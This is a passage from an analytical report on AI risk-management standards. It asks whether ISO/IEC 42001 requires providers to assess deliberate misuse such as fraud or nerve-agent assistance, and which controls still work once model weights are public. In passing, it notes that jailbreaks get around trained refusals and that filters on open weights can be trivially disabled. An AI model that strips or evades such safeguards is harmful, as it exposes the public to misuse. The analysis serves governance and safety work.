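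The draft also departs from Guide 51 by defining intended use as the "use for which an AI system is designed". Guide 51 bases it first on the information supplied with the product. The two definitions can give different results for a general-purpose model. If a company trains a model to be good at chemistry but describes it as a "business assistant", chemistry is an unintended use under Guide 51 but arguably an intended one under the draft. If a developer publishes weights with no description, intended use under Guide 51 depends on how people generally use such products, and people who download weights often alter them.

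Two other terms in the draft may be more useful to a provider worried about criminals. A *restricted use* is one constrained by laws, the organisation's policies or contracts. A *sensitive use* is one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. The guidance has a clause on setting thresholds for both. Weapons work is a restricted use if the provider's terms of service forbid it, and it is also a sensitive use if it could kill people. The provider can examine it under those headings without first deciding whether it counts as foreseeable misuse.

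The EU AI Act is no more explicit about deliberate harm. Article 3(13), as reproduced by *AI Act Documents*, says that reasonably foreseeable misuse can arise from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition does not mention good faith or lawfulness. The reference to other systems has no equivalent in Guide 51 and could cover, for example, an automated agent that sends a chatbot thousands of harmful requests.

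The European Commission's *Recital 65*, which covers risk management for high-risk systems under the Act, uses Guide 51's phrase "readily predictable human behaviour" to explain reasonably foreseeable misuse. It adds that providers should consider that behaviour in the context of the particular system's characteristics and use. People's predictable behaviour with a machine that answers questions in plain language may be quite different from their behaviour with a lawnmower.

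CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard written to support the Act, goes slightly further. It copies the Act's definition and adds the medical-device note that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. It leaves out the word "lawful", which a 2021 paper from the same two standards bodies had added. This only mildly supports the broad reading. A joint committee of the two bodies submitted the draft for comment in May 2026, and the text could change before publication.

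### Shortcuts and crimes

The notes about intentional misuse are weaker evidence than they seem that foreseeable misuse includes deliberate harm, because people can break a rule on purpose without meaning any harm. The Johner Institute gives the example of a patient who shares a lancet, a small blade for drawing blood, with relatives although the instructions say it is for single use. In another example, a hospital technician switches off a respirator's safety alarms because they might distract people. Both act intentionally and dangerously, but neither wants to hurt anyone. The institute's description of the "bad user" is also about shortcuts: ignoring safety instructions, using a device without the required training, or using it for a purpose the manufacturer did not foresee.

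The 2021 paper shows that the distinction is real. CEN and CENELEC also accept that reasonably foreseeable misuse can be intentional, but they exclude users who mean to break the law. So the word "intentional" is not enough to include crime in the definition. The sabotage example is stronger evidence because sabotage is deliberate harm, but it depends on the Johner Institute's account of how two standards fit together.

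The narrow reading is the one in the 2021 paper, and the broad reading includes any misuse the company could foresee. For the pharmacy chatbot, both readings lead to the same conclusion about mistakes and shortcuts, but to different conclusions about most other cases.

| What someone does | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist enters a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms | Included | Included |
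| A pharmacist skips the check on a suggested dose to save time | Included, as a shortcut taken in good faith | Included |
| A campaigner uses the chatbot to write posts under invented names, in a country where that is legal | Unclear, because it is lawful but perhaps not in good faith | Included |
| A fraudster jailbreaks the chatbot to write scam messages | Excluded, unless the exception for security applies | Included |
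| A poisoner asks for a fatal dose, and the chatbot has no safeguard against answering | Excluded | Included |

The campaigner is a problem for the narrow reading because the legality of his conduct depends on where he lives. A provider with users in fifty countries would have to assess his behaviour in some countries but could ignore it in others, even though the posts might be identical.

The last two rows are a bigger problem. If the exception for security covers only people who defeat a safeguard, the provider must consider the fraudster, who had to jailbreak the chatbot, but not the poisoner, who simply asked. A company could then reduce the amount of misuse it has to assess by removing its safeguards, because there would be nothing to defeat. No sensible committee would have wanted that result. Either the exception also covers the poisoner, in which case the narrow reading excludes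 little misuse of general-purpose models, or it covers neither and a provider can ignore jailbreaking.

Shortcuts and crimes do call for different methods. A pharmacist who skips a check will probably stop if the software makes skipping it slower than doing it, whereas a fraudster will look for another way in. A provider can therefore learn a good deal about shortcuts from accident reports but less about fraud, so it also needs people who can think like a fraudster. This difference is a reason to assess shortcuts and crimes separately, but it doesn't justify leaving either out.

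### Can a provider foresee a crime?

Serious crime can be "readily predictable" across the whole population to which a provider releases a model, even though hardly anyone who uses a chatbot wants to build a weapon. A defender of the narrow reading could still reply that such crime is too rare to count, but its rarity only makes it unlikely from any given user.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 10 million people can run a model, and that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting serious harm with it. The expected number of attempts is

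10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

If the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that nobody makes one is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.0045%,

so the chance of at least one attempt is about 99.995%. The provider can't say who will try, but it can be almost certain that someone will.

The chance of an attempt depends mostly on how many people can use the model. If only 10,000 pharmacists could use it, the same rate would give 0.01 expected attempts and about a 1% chance of at least one. Two companies could therefore apply the same definition of foreseeable misuse and reach different conclusions. The specialist company could reasonably treat an attack as a remote possibility, but the company with a public model could not.

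The result also depends on the assumed rate of attempts and on whether attackers act independently. At a rate of one in 100 million, the expected number of attempts among 10 million people falls to 0.1 and the chance of at least one to about 10%. At the original rate, if attackers always worked in groups of ten, the expected number of people making an attempt would still be 10, but the expected number of groups would be one, and the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63%. Nobody knows the true rate, and it must vary with the kind of harm, since there are far more fraudsters than would-be poisoners.

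Even if the assumptions were right, the calculation would estimate only the number of attempts, not how many succeed. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, the expected number of successes would be 0.01, and the chance of any success would be about 1%. The calculation also doesn't measure severity, since it counts someone who plans to empty a pensioner's bank account the same as someone who plans to release a nerve agent. Some of the ten might have made the same attempt with a search engine, in which case the model may have added nothing.

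That is less of a limitation than it seems, because the word "foreseeable" in clause 6.1.4 only determines what the provider has to examine. The risk assessment in clause 6.1.2 covers consequences and, where applicable, "realistic likelihood". Setting a low threshold for foreseeability therefore doesn't imply that a catastrophe is likely.

### Which reading is better?

The narrow reading depends heavily on the 2021 paper, since Guide 51 never mentions unlawful use in its definition. But CEN and CENELEC did not intend the paper to be mandatory, and they offer what they call common understandings instead of definitions. They suggest it as possible input to a future revision of Guide 51, which implies that the guide does not already contain the same limits. They expect these terms to vary in meaning between fields, and advise technical committees to establish their own definitions where relevant.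 A provider can't treat the paper as an authority on ISO/IEC 42001, which a different body wrote two years later for a different purpose.

The paper is also about products that people store, install and maintain. Makers of many such products can sensibly ignore criminals. A crowbar that opens crates will also open windows, so its maker would gain little from studying burglary. A model provider, however, can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious accounts, or decide not to publish the weights. After an open-weight release, its position is closer to the crowbar maker's, but it can do the impact assessment before the release, while it still has all of these options.

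The paper still deserves consideration because two technical boards approved it and it probably reflects how many European product-safety specialists use the phrase. An auditor with that background could accept a narrow assessment in good conscience.

The broad reading is still better for a general-purpose model offered to the public. It gives "misuse" the same meaning in clause 6.1.4 as in B.5.5, it suits an assessment that must cover harm to societies, and it avoids rewarding companies for having no safeguards. It is less compelling for a specialist product with a few thousand known users, mainly because serious abuse is harder to foresee.

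Custom may eventually matter more than any of these arguments. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, obligatory or "generally implied", and a note explains that "generally implied" refers to custom or common practice. If model developers routinely assess deliberate misuse, a developer that doesn't will find it harder to argue that nobody expected it to. But if Ziosi and colleagues are right that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, the custom is only partly established.

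Clause 6.1.4 already requires a provider to define its process for assessing impacts, so the provider can write its own definition of foreseeable misuse into that process now. If the definition excludes people who break the law, an auditor can ask how the provider considered the guidance on deepfakes and elections in B.5.5. The provider could rightly reply that the guidance is not binding, but it would be harder to explain why it considered fraud unforeseeable.

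## What must a provider do about a misuse risk it has found?

Suppose a provider plans to publish the weights of a general-purpose model, and its impact assessment finds that the model could help someone with little training make a nerve agent. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the provider to assess the risk, compare it with risk criteria, choose a treatment, decide which controls the treatment needs, and get a manager's approval for whatever risk remains. At almost every step, the provider makes a choice that can change the outcome.

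The provider first has to decide how much the finding matters, because clause 6.1.4 only requires it to "consider" the results of the impact assessment in the risk assessment. In practice, it would struggle to leave the misuse risk out, because it must keep the results of both assessments and anyone who compared them would notice that the worst finding was missing.

### Risk to whom?

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines risk as "effect of uncertainty", and a note explains that an effect is a positive or negative deviation from the expected. Risk therefore includes both the chance that a stranger uses the model to poison people and the chance that developers adopt the model faster than the provider had planned. This broad definition is normal in ISO's management standards, which exist to help an organisation reach its objectives, because both good and bad surprises affect those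 objectives.

Clause 6.1.2 requires the provider's process to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". The provider sets those objectives itself, though they must be consistent with its AI policy and take account of applicable requirements. B.9.3 and Annex C list safety as an example objective, but no clause requires an objective about public safety. A provider whose objectives are to double its downloads and cut its computing costs could therefore argue that a poisoning in another country prevents neither, and so is not a risk it must identify.

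The clause limits this argument by requiring the provider to assess an identified risk's potential consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. The provider therefore can't record the nerve agent as a publicity problem and leave out the victims. The weakness comes earlier, when the provider identifies risks, because harm to outsiders counts only if it threatens the provider's objectives. A mass poisoning would count, since lawsuits and public anger would threaten almost any objective, but thousands of small frauds, each too minor for anyone to trace to the model, might not. For those frauds, the main safeguard is the duty to consider the impact assessment.

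Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, whereas a draft European quality standard for AI manages risk to people outside it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) makes a similar criticism of ISO/IEC documents in general, that they focus on the organisation and miss the Act's concern with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. This goes too far as a description of clause 6.1.2, which names individuals and societies. But the critics are right that the organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. The analysis includes harm to the people the nerve agent would kill, but they have no say in that decision.

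A provider can choose a definition of risk that puts those people first. According to a note to clause 6.1.1, definitions of risk vary between industries, and an organisation can use one from its own sector, such as the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51. *Safety aspects — Guidelines for their inclusion in standards* (2014), as the guide is titled, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under this definition, extra downloads are no longer a risk, and harm to strangers counts whatever the provider's objectives are. The nerve agent fits the definition well, but election deepfakes fall outside the guide's idea of harm.

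The note mentions only Guide 51's definition of risk. The guide also defines tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". A provider can adopt the guide's definition of risk and still decide for itself what level is tolerable.

### Likelihood and criteria

After assessing the consequences, the provider must assess, "where applicable, the realistic likelihood" of the risk. The standard does not explain when likelihood is applicable or what makes an estimate realistic. This matters for weapons, because there are few past cases to count. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that risk managers may need expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates, where historical data are sparse or absent. They add that its limits for the most capable AI systems remain underexplored. A provider could satisfy the clause either by choosing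 a low figure because nobody is known to have made a nerve agent this way, or by deciding that it can't estimate the likelihood and judging the risk by severity alone.

The provider then compares the result with its risk criteria. Clause 6.1.1 requires it to establish and maintain criteria that support "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks", but does not specify which risks are acceptable. A note refers to ISO/IEC 23894 and one other standard for help in deciding how much risk to take.

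That standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. Organisations can customise the guidance to their circumstances. It contains no requirements and is not a basis for certification, according to *Risk Management and ISO/IEC 23894* (2022), a standards workshop presentation by Deussen, a Microsoft employee who edited the document. According to his slides, it addresses risks to the organisation and treats effects on individuals, society and the environment as part of managing those risks.

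His slides list what an organisation should consider when it defines its criteria:

- the kinds of uncertainty that can affect its objectives
- how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood
- time-related factors
- consistent use of measurements
- how it will determine the level of risk
- how it will account for combinations and sequences of risks
- its own capacity.

This list is useful, but it does not include a level of risk that everyone must avoid. Ziosi and colleagues describe a technique called risk bearing capacity, which caps risk at what the organisation could absorb without endangering itself or its plans. That makes sense for a company's debts, but it is a poor guide to misuse because a rich company could survive a disaster that killed many other people.

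Other advice in ISO/IEC 23894 would help more. Organisations should seek to discuss harms and benefits with diverse internal and external groups, and should have ways of identifying emerging uses and actors. Deussen also lists the assets of individuals and society, as well as the organisation's own, among the things to identify. A provider that followed this advice would probably talk to chemists and the police before it scored the nerve-agent risk, but it could hold a certificate without doing so.

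### Treatment, controls and acceptance

If the risk is unacceptable under the criteria, the provider must treat it, which does not always mean reducing it. The options on Deussen's slides include not starting the activity, removing the source of the risk, and changing its likelihood or consequences. They also include sharing the risk through contracts or insurance, taking more risk to pursue an opportunity, and retaining the risk "by informed decision". Ziosi and colleagues write "mitigation" instead of "treatment" to exclude options such as transfer and acceptance, which do not themselves reduce harm. Insurance might pay the provider's legal bills after a poisoning, but it wouldn't make the poisoning less likely. Clause 6.1.3 requires only that the provider select "appropriate" options.

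The provider must next determine every control it needs to carry out the chosen treatment, and compare these controls with Annex A to check that it has omitted nothing necessary. This check reveals few missing safeguards against misuse, because none of the 38 controls in Annex A mentions misuse, jailbreaking or fine-tuning. The most relevant ones require an organisation to define its tests, document a deployment plan, monitor the system in operation and give outsiders a way to report harm. A provider could adopt all of these without ever deciding whether to keep nerve-agent chemistry out of the training data. Clause 6.1.3 also requires the provider to identify any controls it needs beyond Annex A, and it would have to add most real safeguards against misuse at that step.

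The provider must justify in its statement of applicability the controls it includes and those it excludes. It may exclude a control if the risk assessment did not find it necessary. A low risk score can therefore justify both accepting the risk and leaving out controls that might have reduced it. The provider can also exclude a control for specific systems. For example, it could keep a monitoring control for its chat service but exclude it for the published weights. The clause sets no standard for how good a justification must be.

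The provider can't easily hide the risk itself. According to a note to the definition of the statement of applicability, all identified risks and the controls that address them "shall be reflected" in the statement. A provider could dispute how far a note binds it, but an auditor who found no mention of the nerve agent there could reasonably ask why.

Finally, "designated management" must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment. The standard sets no upper limit on that risk, and it doesn't specify how senior these managers must be or whether they must be independent of the people who want the release. Clause 9.2.2 requires internal audits to be impartial, but there is no similar rule for accepting a risk. The head of the product team could therefore sign off on the release risk if the company has given her that authority.

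The provider has much less freedom once it has written its risk treatment plan. Clause 8.3 requires it to implement the plan and verify that the plan works. If a treatment doesn't work, the provider must review it and update the plan. The specific steps required depend on what the provider put in the plan.

### Two providers with the same score

A provider's risk criteria can determine whether it must treat a risk. In an invented example, two providers plan to publish the weights of equally capable models. Both score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, and both give the nerve-agent risk a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5. Provider A multiplies the two numbers and accepts any score under 6, so it accepts this risk. Provider B must treat the risk, because its criteria require it to treat any risk with a severity of 5, however unlikely.

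| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the criteria | 1 × 5 = 5, so the risk is acceptable | Severity is 5, so the risk needs treatment |
| Treatment | None | Keep the weights private and offer hosted access |
| Statement of applicability | Records the risk, with no added control | Records the risk, with filters and account monitoring as added controls |
| What managers accept | The whole risk | The risk that remains in the hosted service |
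| Release decision | Publish the weights | Do not publish the weights |

Both providers can conform to ISO/IEC 42001, because each has set criteria, applied them, documented the result and obtained approval. A customer who saw only their certificates could not tell which had accepted the risk. B's criterion left it free to choose another treatment, such as removing dangerous chemistry from the training data, and then publish the weights, but A's criterion did not require it to look for a treatment.

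Under A's method, a risk with a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1 also scores 5, so the near-certainty that someone will use the model to write rude poems counts the same as the nerve agent. The numbers on each scale only rank risks. If severity 5 means a thousand deaths and severity 1 means a moment's embarrassment, the first is far more than five times as severe as the second. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

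The result also depends on where A draws the boundaries between its likelihood scores. Suppose specialists estimate a 2% chance each year that someone uses the published model to kill a thousand people. If a likelihood of 1 covers anything up to 5% a year, the score is 5 and A accepts the risk. If it covers only chances up to 1%, the likelihood becomes 2, the score becomes 10, and A must treat the risk. The expected number of deaths is 20 a year in both cases:

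0.02 × 1,000 = 20.

Scoring risks one at a time hides their combined size. If A had ten such risks, each with an independent 2% chance of happening in a year, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%.

On the wider scale, A could accept all ten. Deussen's list includes combinations of risks, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks often omit or only imply the criteria for judging total risk.

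The standard places some limits on A. Clause 6.1.2 requires a process that produces "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated, so A would have difficulty defending a likelihood scale it changed after seeing an inconvenient score. A's policy must also commit it to meeting applicable requirements, so it can't use its own criteria to override a law that forbids the release. An auditor could also ask whether A's method is valid if it gives limericks and nerve agents the same score. But the clause doesn't define "valid", and multiplying likelihood by severity is a familiar method.

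B's stricter criterion also gives it more ways to fail an audit. B has to show that its filters and monitoring work, and an auditor could record a nonconformity if B never tested them. A has no safeguards against this risk, so it has none to test. A provider that cared only about passing its audit would have a reason to prefer A's criterion.

### Can a provider treat the risk by informing its customer?

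If Provider A wants to address the nerve agent risk without withholding the weights, the guidance in B.10.4 offers an easy option. A provider can identify risks in how a customer uses its product and treat them by giving the customer appropriate information, "so that the customer can then treat the corresponding risks". For example, it can tell the customer the limits of the domain in which the system is valid.

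Telling the customer about a risk works well when the customer wants to avoid the harm and can do so. If a company tells a hospital that it has never tested its chatbot on children's doses, the hospital can block questions about children.

Relying on users to treat the risk fails when the user is the source of the harm, because a poisoner does not want to treat it. A warning to users under B.8.2 fails for the same reason. A licence that forbids weapons work gives the provider grounds for complaint afterwards, but it is unlikely to deter someone who already knows that poisoning people is illegal. With an open-weight release, the provider may not even know who that person is.

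Information can still help with misuse when an honest company stands between the provider and the user. If a cloud company plans to host the model, the provider can warn it that the model's refusals are easy to remove, and the cloud company can add its own filters. But those filters only protect people from misuse by that company's users, not by someone who downloads the weights directly.

The standard gives an auditor grounds to object if a provider lists a notice as its only treatment. Clause 6.1.3 requires "appropriate" treatment options, and it is hard to see how a warning to a poisoner is appropriate. Clause 8.3 requires the provider to verify that its plan is effective, which it could hardly do for such a warning. Control A.10.2 and the controls next to it also share an objective that the organisation "remains accountable" when third parties are involved. However, the provider can avoid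 the objection by recording the risk as accepted rather than treated, because it then has no treatment to verify.

Guide 51 sets an order of priority for reducing risk: inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. According to the guide, features built into a product are likely to remain effective, whereas guards can fail or people can get around them, and users might not follow instructions. Guards "shall" be used when design alone can't reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough, and information "shall not" substitute for proper use of the other measures.

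The order transfers to AI fairly well. Ziosi and colleagues compare filtering dangerous material out of the training data with inherently safe design, because both act before the hazard exists. Filters around a hosted chat service resemble guards, and a usage policy is information. A trained refusal is harder to place because it is part of the model, like a design feature, but a jailbreaker can get around it, as with a guard. For the nerve agent, a provider following Guide 51 would first ask whether it could build a model without the dangerous knowledge. It would also have to check that the fix didn't create another intolerable risk, for example by leaving the model unable to help a doctor treat a poisoning.

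ISO/IEC 42001 sets no such order for treating risks, so a provider may go straight to a notice or to accepting the risk. Guide 51 doesn't impose one on providers either, because its "shall" is addressed to people who write standards. A company that borrows the guide's definition of risk does not take on its other requirements by doing so.

### Is this much discretion justified?

The standard has to work for any organisation "regardless of size, type and nature", including a bank that scores loans, a farm that predicts its harvest and a developer whose model might help with weapons. A limit on nerve-agent risk would be irrelevant to the farm, and no single threshold could cover both unfair loans and poisonings. According to Dhiman, the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. This approach is reasonable where a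 law or contract defines unacceptable risk.

The provider's discretion also has limits. Clause 8.1 requires a provider to monitor whether its controls work and to consider corrective action if they don't. Top managers must review the management system at planned intervals, taking account of changes outside the company, and clause 10.1 requires continual improvement. Provider A therefore cannot score the nerve agent risk only once. If a later risk assessment raises the likelihood to 2, the score rises to 10, and A's own criterion requires treatment. A must also document its reasoning and obtain a manager's approval, which may discourage people from accepting a risk they would be ashamed to defend.

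Fixed thresholds would also become outdated. A committee setting a limit in 2023 would have based it on that year's models, and specialists still disagree about how to measure these risks. Even Guide 51, which is stricter in other ways, sets no numerical limit. It allows drafters to weigh cost-effectiveness in setting tolerable risk and advises them to review the tolerable level as technology and knowledge develop.

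Critics can answer most of this by pointing to older industries. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 1988 American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The 2% annual chance in the invented example is 200 times the British nuclear limit, although a power station and a published model are hard to compare. These limits have gone out of date slowly because they describe harm to people rather than what a machine can do. Ziosi and colleagues also note that in aviation the regulator, not the individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

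AI developers more often use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger safeguards. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some would stop development or withhold release at a threshold, while others would add stronger protections. Developers often leave no safety margin for errors in their tests. As a result, outsiders struggle to compare companies' decisions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers similar evidence. It scored developers' published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, including explicit risk tolerances, adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores were low, which the study attributes partly to the field being young. Six companies had committed to publishing frameworks but had not done so. ISO/IEC 42001 allows companies to keep their criteria private, so a company might have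 better ones than it publishes. But the study gives little reason to assume that developers will set demanding limits unless required to.

Even if a standard for everyone cannot set a single risk tolerance, ISO/IEC 42001 could have required each organisation to state and justify its own tolerance for deaths among outsiders. It could also have required them to reduce serious risks as low as is reasonably practicable, a principle that Ziosi and colleagues list among established methods. An organisation such as a farm could meet either requirement in an afternoon. The duty to improve in clause 10.1 covers only the "suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of the management system, so a company could meet it by improving its forms and meetings while its models became more dangerous.

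The critics' case is strongest for open-weight releases. The duties to monitor, verify and correct are a fair substitute for fixed limits only if a provider can still correct its mistakes. If A had kept its model on its own servers, it could respond to a score of 10 by adding filters or closing the service. Once it has published the weights, the same clauses still require it to treat the risk, but it can no longer keep the weights private.

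## Which controls still work once the weights are public?

No control in Annex A mentions misuse, but several could help a provider notice or stop it. After an open-weight release, a provider can usually still carry out these controls well enough to pass an audit, even if they no longer hinder anyone who intends harm.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer can no longer limit requests, update safeguards or investigate abuse on a downloaded copy of a model. The table assumes that the provider has adopted every control listed.

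| Control | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4, verification and validation (testing) | The provider can retest at any time and withdraw a model that fails | The provider can retest, but cannot withdraw a model that fails |
| A.6.2.5, deployment plan | Managers can reverse a bad decision | Managers cannot reverse the decision |
| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | The provider sees requests and can repair the system for everyone | The provider sees only public traces, and nobody has to install its repairs |
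| A.6.2.8, event logs | The provider can record every request | The provider has no logs of other people's copies |
| A.8.2, information for users | The provider can show notices inside the service | The provider can publish documents, which others may drop when they pass the model on |
| A.8.3, reports of harm | The provider can trace a report to an account and close it | The provider can receive a report but cannot stop the user |
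| A.8.4, communicating incidents | The provider can write to account holders | The provider can post a public notice |
| A.9.4, intended use | Probably covers only the provider's own use | Probably covers only the provider's own use |
| A.10.2, allocating responsibilities | The provider can agree a contract with each customer | The provider can attach terms for people it may never identify |

### Is publishing weights a deployment?

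Control A.6.2.5 requires a provider to document a deployment plan and to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". Clause 3 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition does not define deployment, so a provider could argue that uploading the weights is not deployment, because the people who install and run the model deploy it. Some of the guidance uses the word this way. B.9.4, for instance, recommends deploying a system according to the instructions that come with it, which is advice for the recipient.

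However, publishing weights is best treated as deployment. According to the control's own guidance in B.6.2.5, "software and model can be deployed independently", so an organisation can deploy a model with no software around it. The same passage recommends setting requirements, which it calls release criteria, to meet before "release and deployment". Ziosi and colleagues also count the release of a standalone model as a deployment, and Meta describes its Advanced AI Scaling Framework as covering its deployments "whether they're open" or more restricted.

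The provider would gain little by successfully arguing that every downloader is a deployer. It would still have to ensure that its requirements are met before downloaders deploy the model, and it can do that only before it publishes the weights.

A test of a hosted chatbot measures the model and its filters together, but an open-weight release gives people the model alone. A provider that reuses its chatbot's test results therefore hasn't tested the model as released. B.6.2.4 recommends a plan to evaluate a system's components as well as the whole, so a provider that follows the guidance should also test the model without its filters.

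An organisation can also publish a filter alongside the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, says that anyone with the weights can trivially disable such a filter. It still recommends including one because a filter helps honest developers prevent accidents and deters unskilled abusers.

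The provider's duties do not clearly end with publication. B.6.1.3 lets an organisation specify its own life cycle stages, so a provider might try to end the life cycle at the upload. But clause 8.2 requires risk assessments at planned intervals, with no exemption for published models, and control A.5.5 covers societal impacts throughout a system's life cycle. Control A.4.6 mentions "decommissioning" among the activities that need competent staff, and an open-weight provider can't fully decommission its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the provider also can't guarantee that users will adopt updates.

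### Monitoring, repairs and logs

Control A.6.2.6 requires the provider to define and document what its system needs for ongoing operation, which should include monitoring, repairs, updates and support. Even for a hosted service, the guidance is mostly about performance, including errors, failures and changes in the data the system receives. A chatbot that writes fluent scam messages is working well by these measures, so a provider that wants to detect abuse has to add that goal itself.

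B.6.2.6 recommends considering whether unexpected uses are appropriate, but gives no guidance on what to do about inappropriate ones. If someone uses a downloaded copy to write threats, the provider has to hear about it, perhaps from the news, and can then only publish a warning or change its next release. The recommendation is also less useful to a provider that designed its model for "any lawful task", because its intended uses then include legal but harmful ones.

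Tse and colleagues suggest that developers monitor a published model indirectly by studying how people abuse comparable hosted systems, examining altered copies that people have posted publicly, and sharing warnings with other organisations. A provider that runs a chat service on the same model is well placed to do the first, since a trick that works on the service will probably work on a downloaded copy. But these methods show kinds of misuse without identifying who is responsible, and Tse and colleagues accept that they don't close the gap in monitoring.

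Providers are also limited in how they can repair a model once its weights are public. The guidance on technical documentation, B.6.2.7, suggests a plan for managing failures that could include rolling the system back, turning off features, updating it or notifying customers. An open-weight provider can't roll back other people's copies or turn off features in them. It can offer an update, but someone who benefits from the old model's flaws has no reason to install it.

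Control A.6.2.8 requires the provider to determine when to keep event logs, "at the minimum when the AI system is in use". The sensible reading is that the provider must log the copies it operates. The literal wording could also include copies that other people run, but the provider could not comply because it does not control what they record. The guidance supports the narrower reading by recommending logs for the systems that an organisation *deploys*, although this is hard to reconcile with treating publication as deployment. For a hosted service, the logs could show that one customer had asked for a fatal dose forty times in different wording.

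### Information, reports and incidents

Information is the easiest thing to provide with an open-weight model. Most developers publish a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how it performs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, as of 11 January 2026. It found a card for 99.6% of the models and safety-specific fields for 75.2%. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, and didn't explain how the developer had tested the model or when its safeguards failed.

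A model card with few details could satisfy control A.8.2, which requires a provider to determine and provide "the necessary information" to users, but it would not help a cloud company decide which filters to add. A more detailed card could also help a fraudster, so the provider could publish only the conclusion and give the details of an attack to companies that host the model.

Control A.8.3 requires the provider to give people a way to report harm. People can still send reports once the weights are public, but they may not know whose model caused the harm. Tse and colleagues explain that a hosted service can add a watermark or other label to everything it generates, whereas someone running an open-weight model can leave the label out or remove it. Even if a woman who finds a deepfake of herself online complains to the right provider, the most the provider can do about the copy of the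 model that made it is consider the harm in its next risk assessment.

The incident communication plan under A.8.4 covers only users, and an open-weight provider does not know who most of its users are. The provider can post a notice where people download the model, which will reach developers who check for updates. The control does not cover victims of misuse, who may never have used the model, although the guidance also mentions obligations to notify other interested parties.

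### Whose use does control A.9.4 cover?

Control A.9.4 requires the organisation to "ensure that the AI system is used according to the intended uses", but does not specify whose use it covers. If it covers everyone's use, a provider that has adopted the control is answerable for every user's conduct. A hosted provider would breach it whenever a customer jailbroke the chatbot, and an open-weight provider would have committed to something impossible.

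The narrower reading is that the organisation must keep its *own* use within the intended uses. The text favours this reading for several reasons:

- The stated objective of A.9 is to ensure that "the organization uses AI systems responsibly". According to a note to clause 6.1.3, a control implicitly includes its objective.
- B.9.2 lists things to settle before using a system, such as approvals, costs and rules about where to obtain it. These are a buyer's concerns, or those of a company using its own software.
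- B.9.4 recommends that an organisation with concerns about a correctly deployed system tell its own staff and any third-party suppliers. A provider worried about its customers would have no reason to write to its suppliers.
- Annex A deals with customers and third parties separately, in A.10.

The best evidence for the broad reading is the word "ensure" and the advice in B.9.4 to keep logs that can show people are using the system as intended. A hosted provider could keep such logs of its customers' use, but the advice makes equal sense for a hospital checking how its own staff use a chatbot, and it can't outweigh the objective.

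On the narrow reading, a provider does not breach A.9.4 when an outsider misuses its model, whether it hosts the model or has published the weights. But then it can't cite A.9.4 in its statement of applicability as a safeguard against such misuse. It needs other controls, because clauses 6.1.3 and 6.1.4 still apply.

The control is still useful downstream. A certified hospital that downloads the weights and has adopted A.9.4 must use the model in line with the accompanying documentation, including any restrictions on use. That protects patients from a careless hospital, but it is unlikely to bind a fraudster working alone, who would probably not be certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

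### What can a licence do about anonymous downloaders?

Control A.10.2 requires the provider to ensure that responsibilities in the AI system's life cycle are allocated among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. The guidance recommends documenting every party involved and its role. An open-weight provider can't name them all, but it can allocate responsibilities by type of party. Companies that adapt the model could be responsible for retesting it, and companies that host it could be responsible for monitoring for abuse. Hosting companies may accept this, especially if they need the provider's help, but anonymous downloaders haven't agreed to any responsibilities unless the download terms bind them.

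Those terms can come from a licence or an acceptable-use policy. The licence lets people copy, change and share the model, sometimes with conditions, and the policy lists prohibited uses. Chae and colleagues found a reference to an acceptable-use policy for only 21.2% of the 500 models, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0.

The Apache 2.0 licence fits badly with a ban on harmful uses. It grants broad rights without limiting the purpose, does not require people to accept it before they receive a copy, and sets out all the conditions for passing the work on. According to Chae and colleagues, this leaves no room for an added rule against, say, weapons work. They give the example of Alibaba's Qwen models. Most have an Apache licence, but a separate usage policy, which the model cards do not mention, restricts how people may use them. Such a provider would struggle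 to show an auditor how it had allocated responsibilities, because its licence permits uses that its policy forbids.

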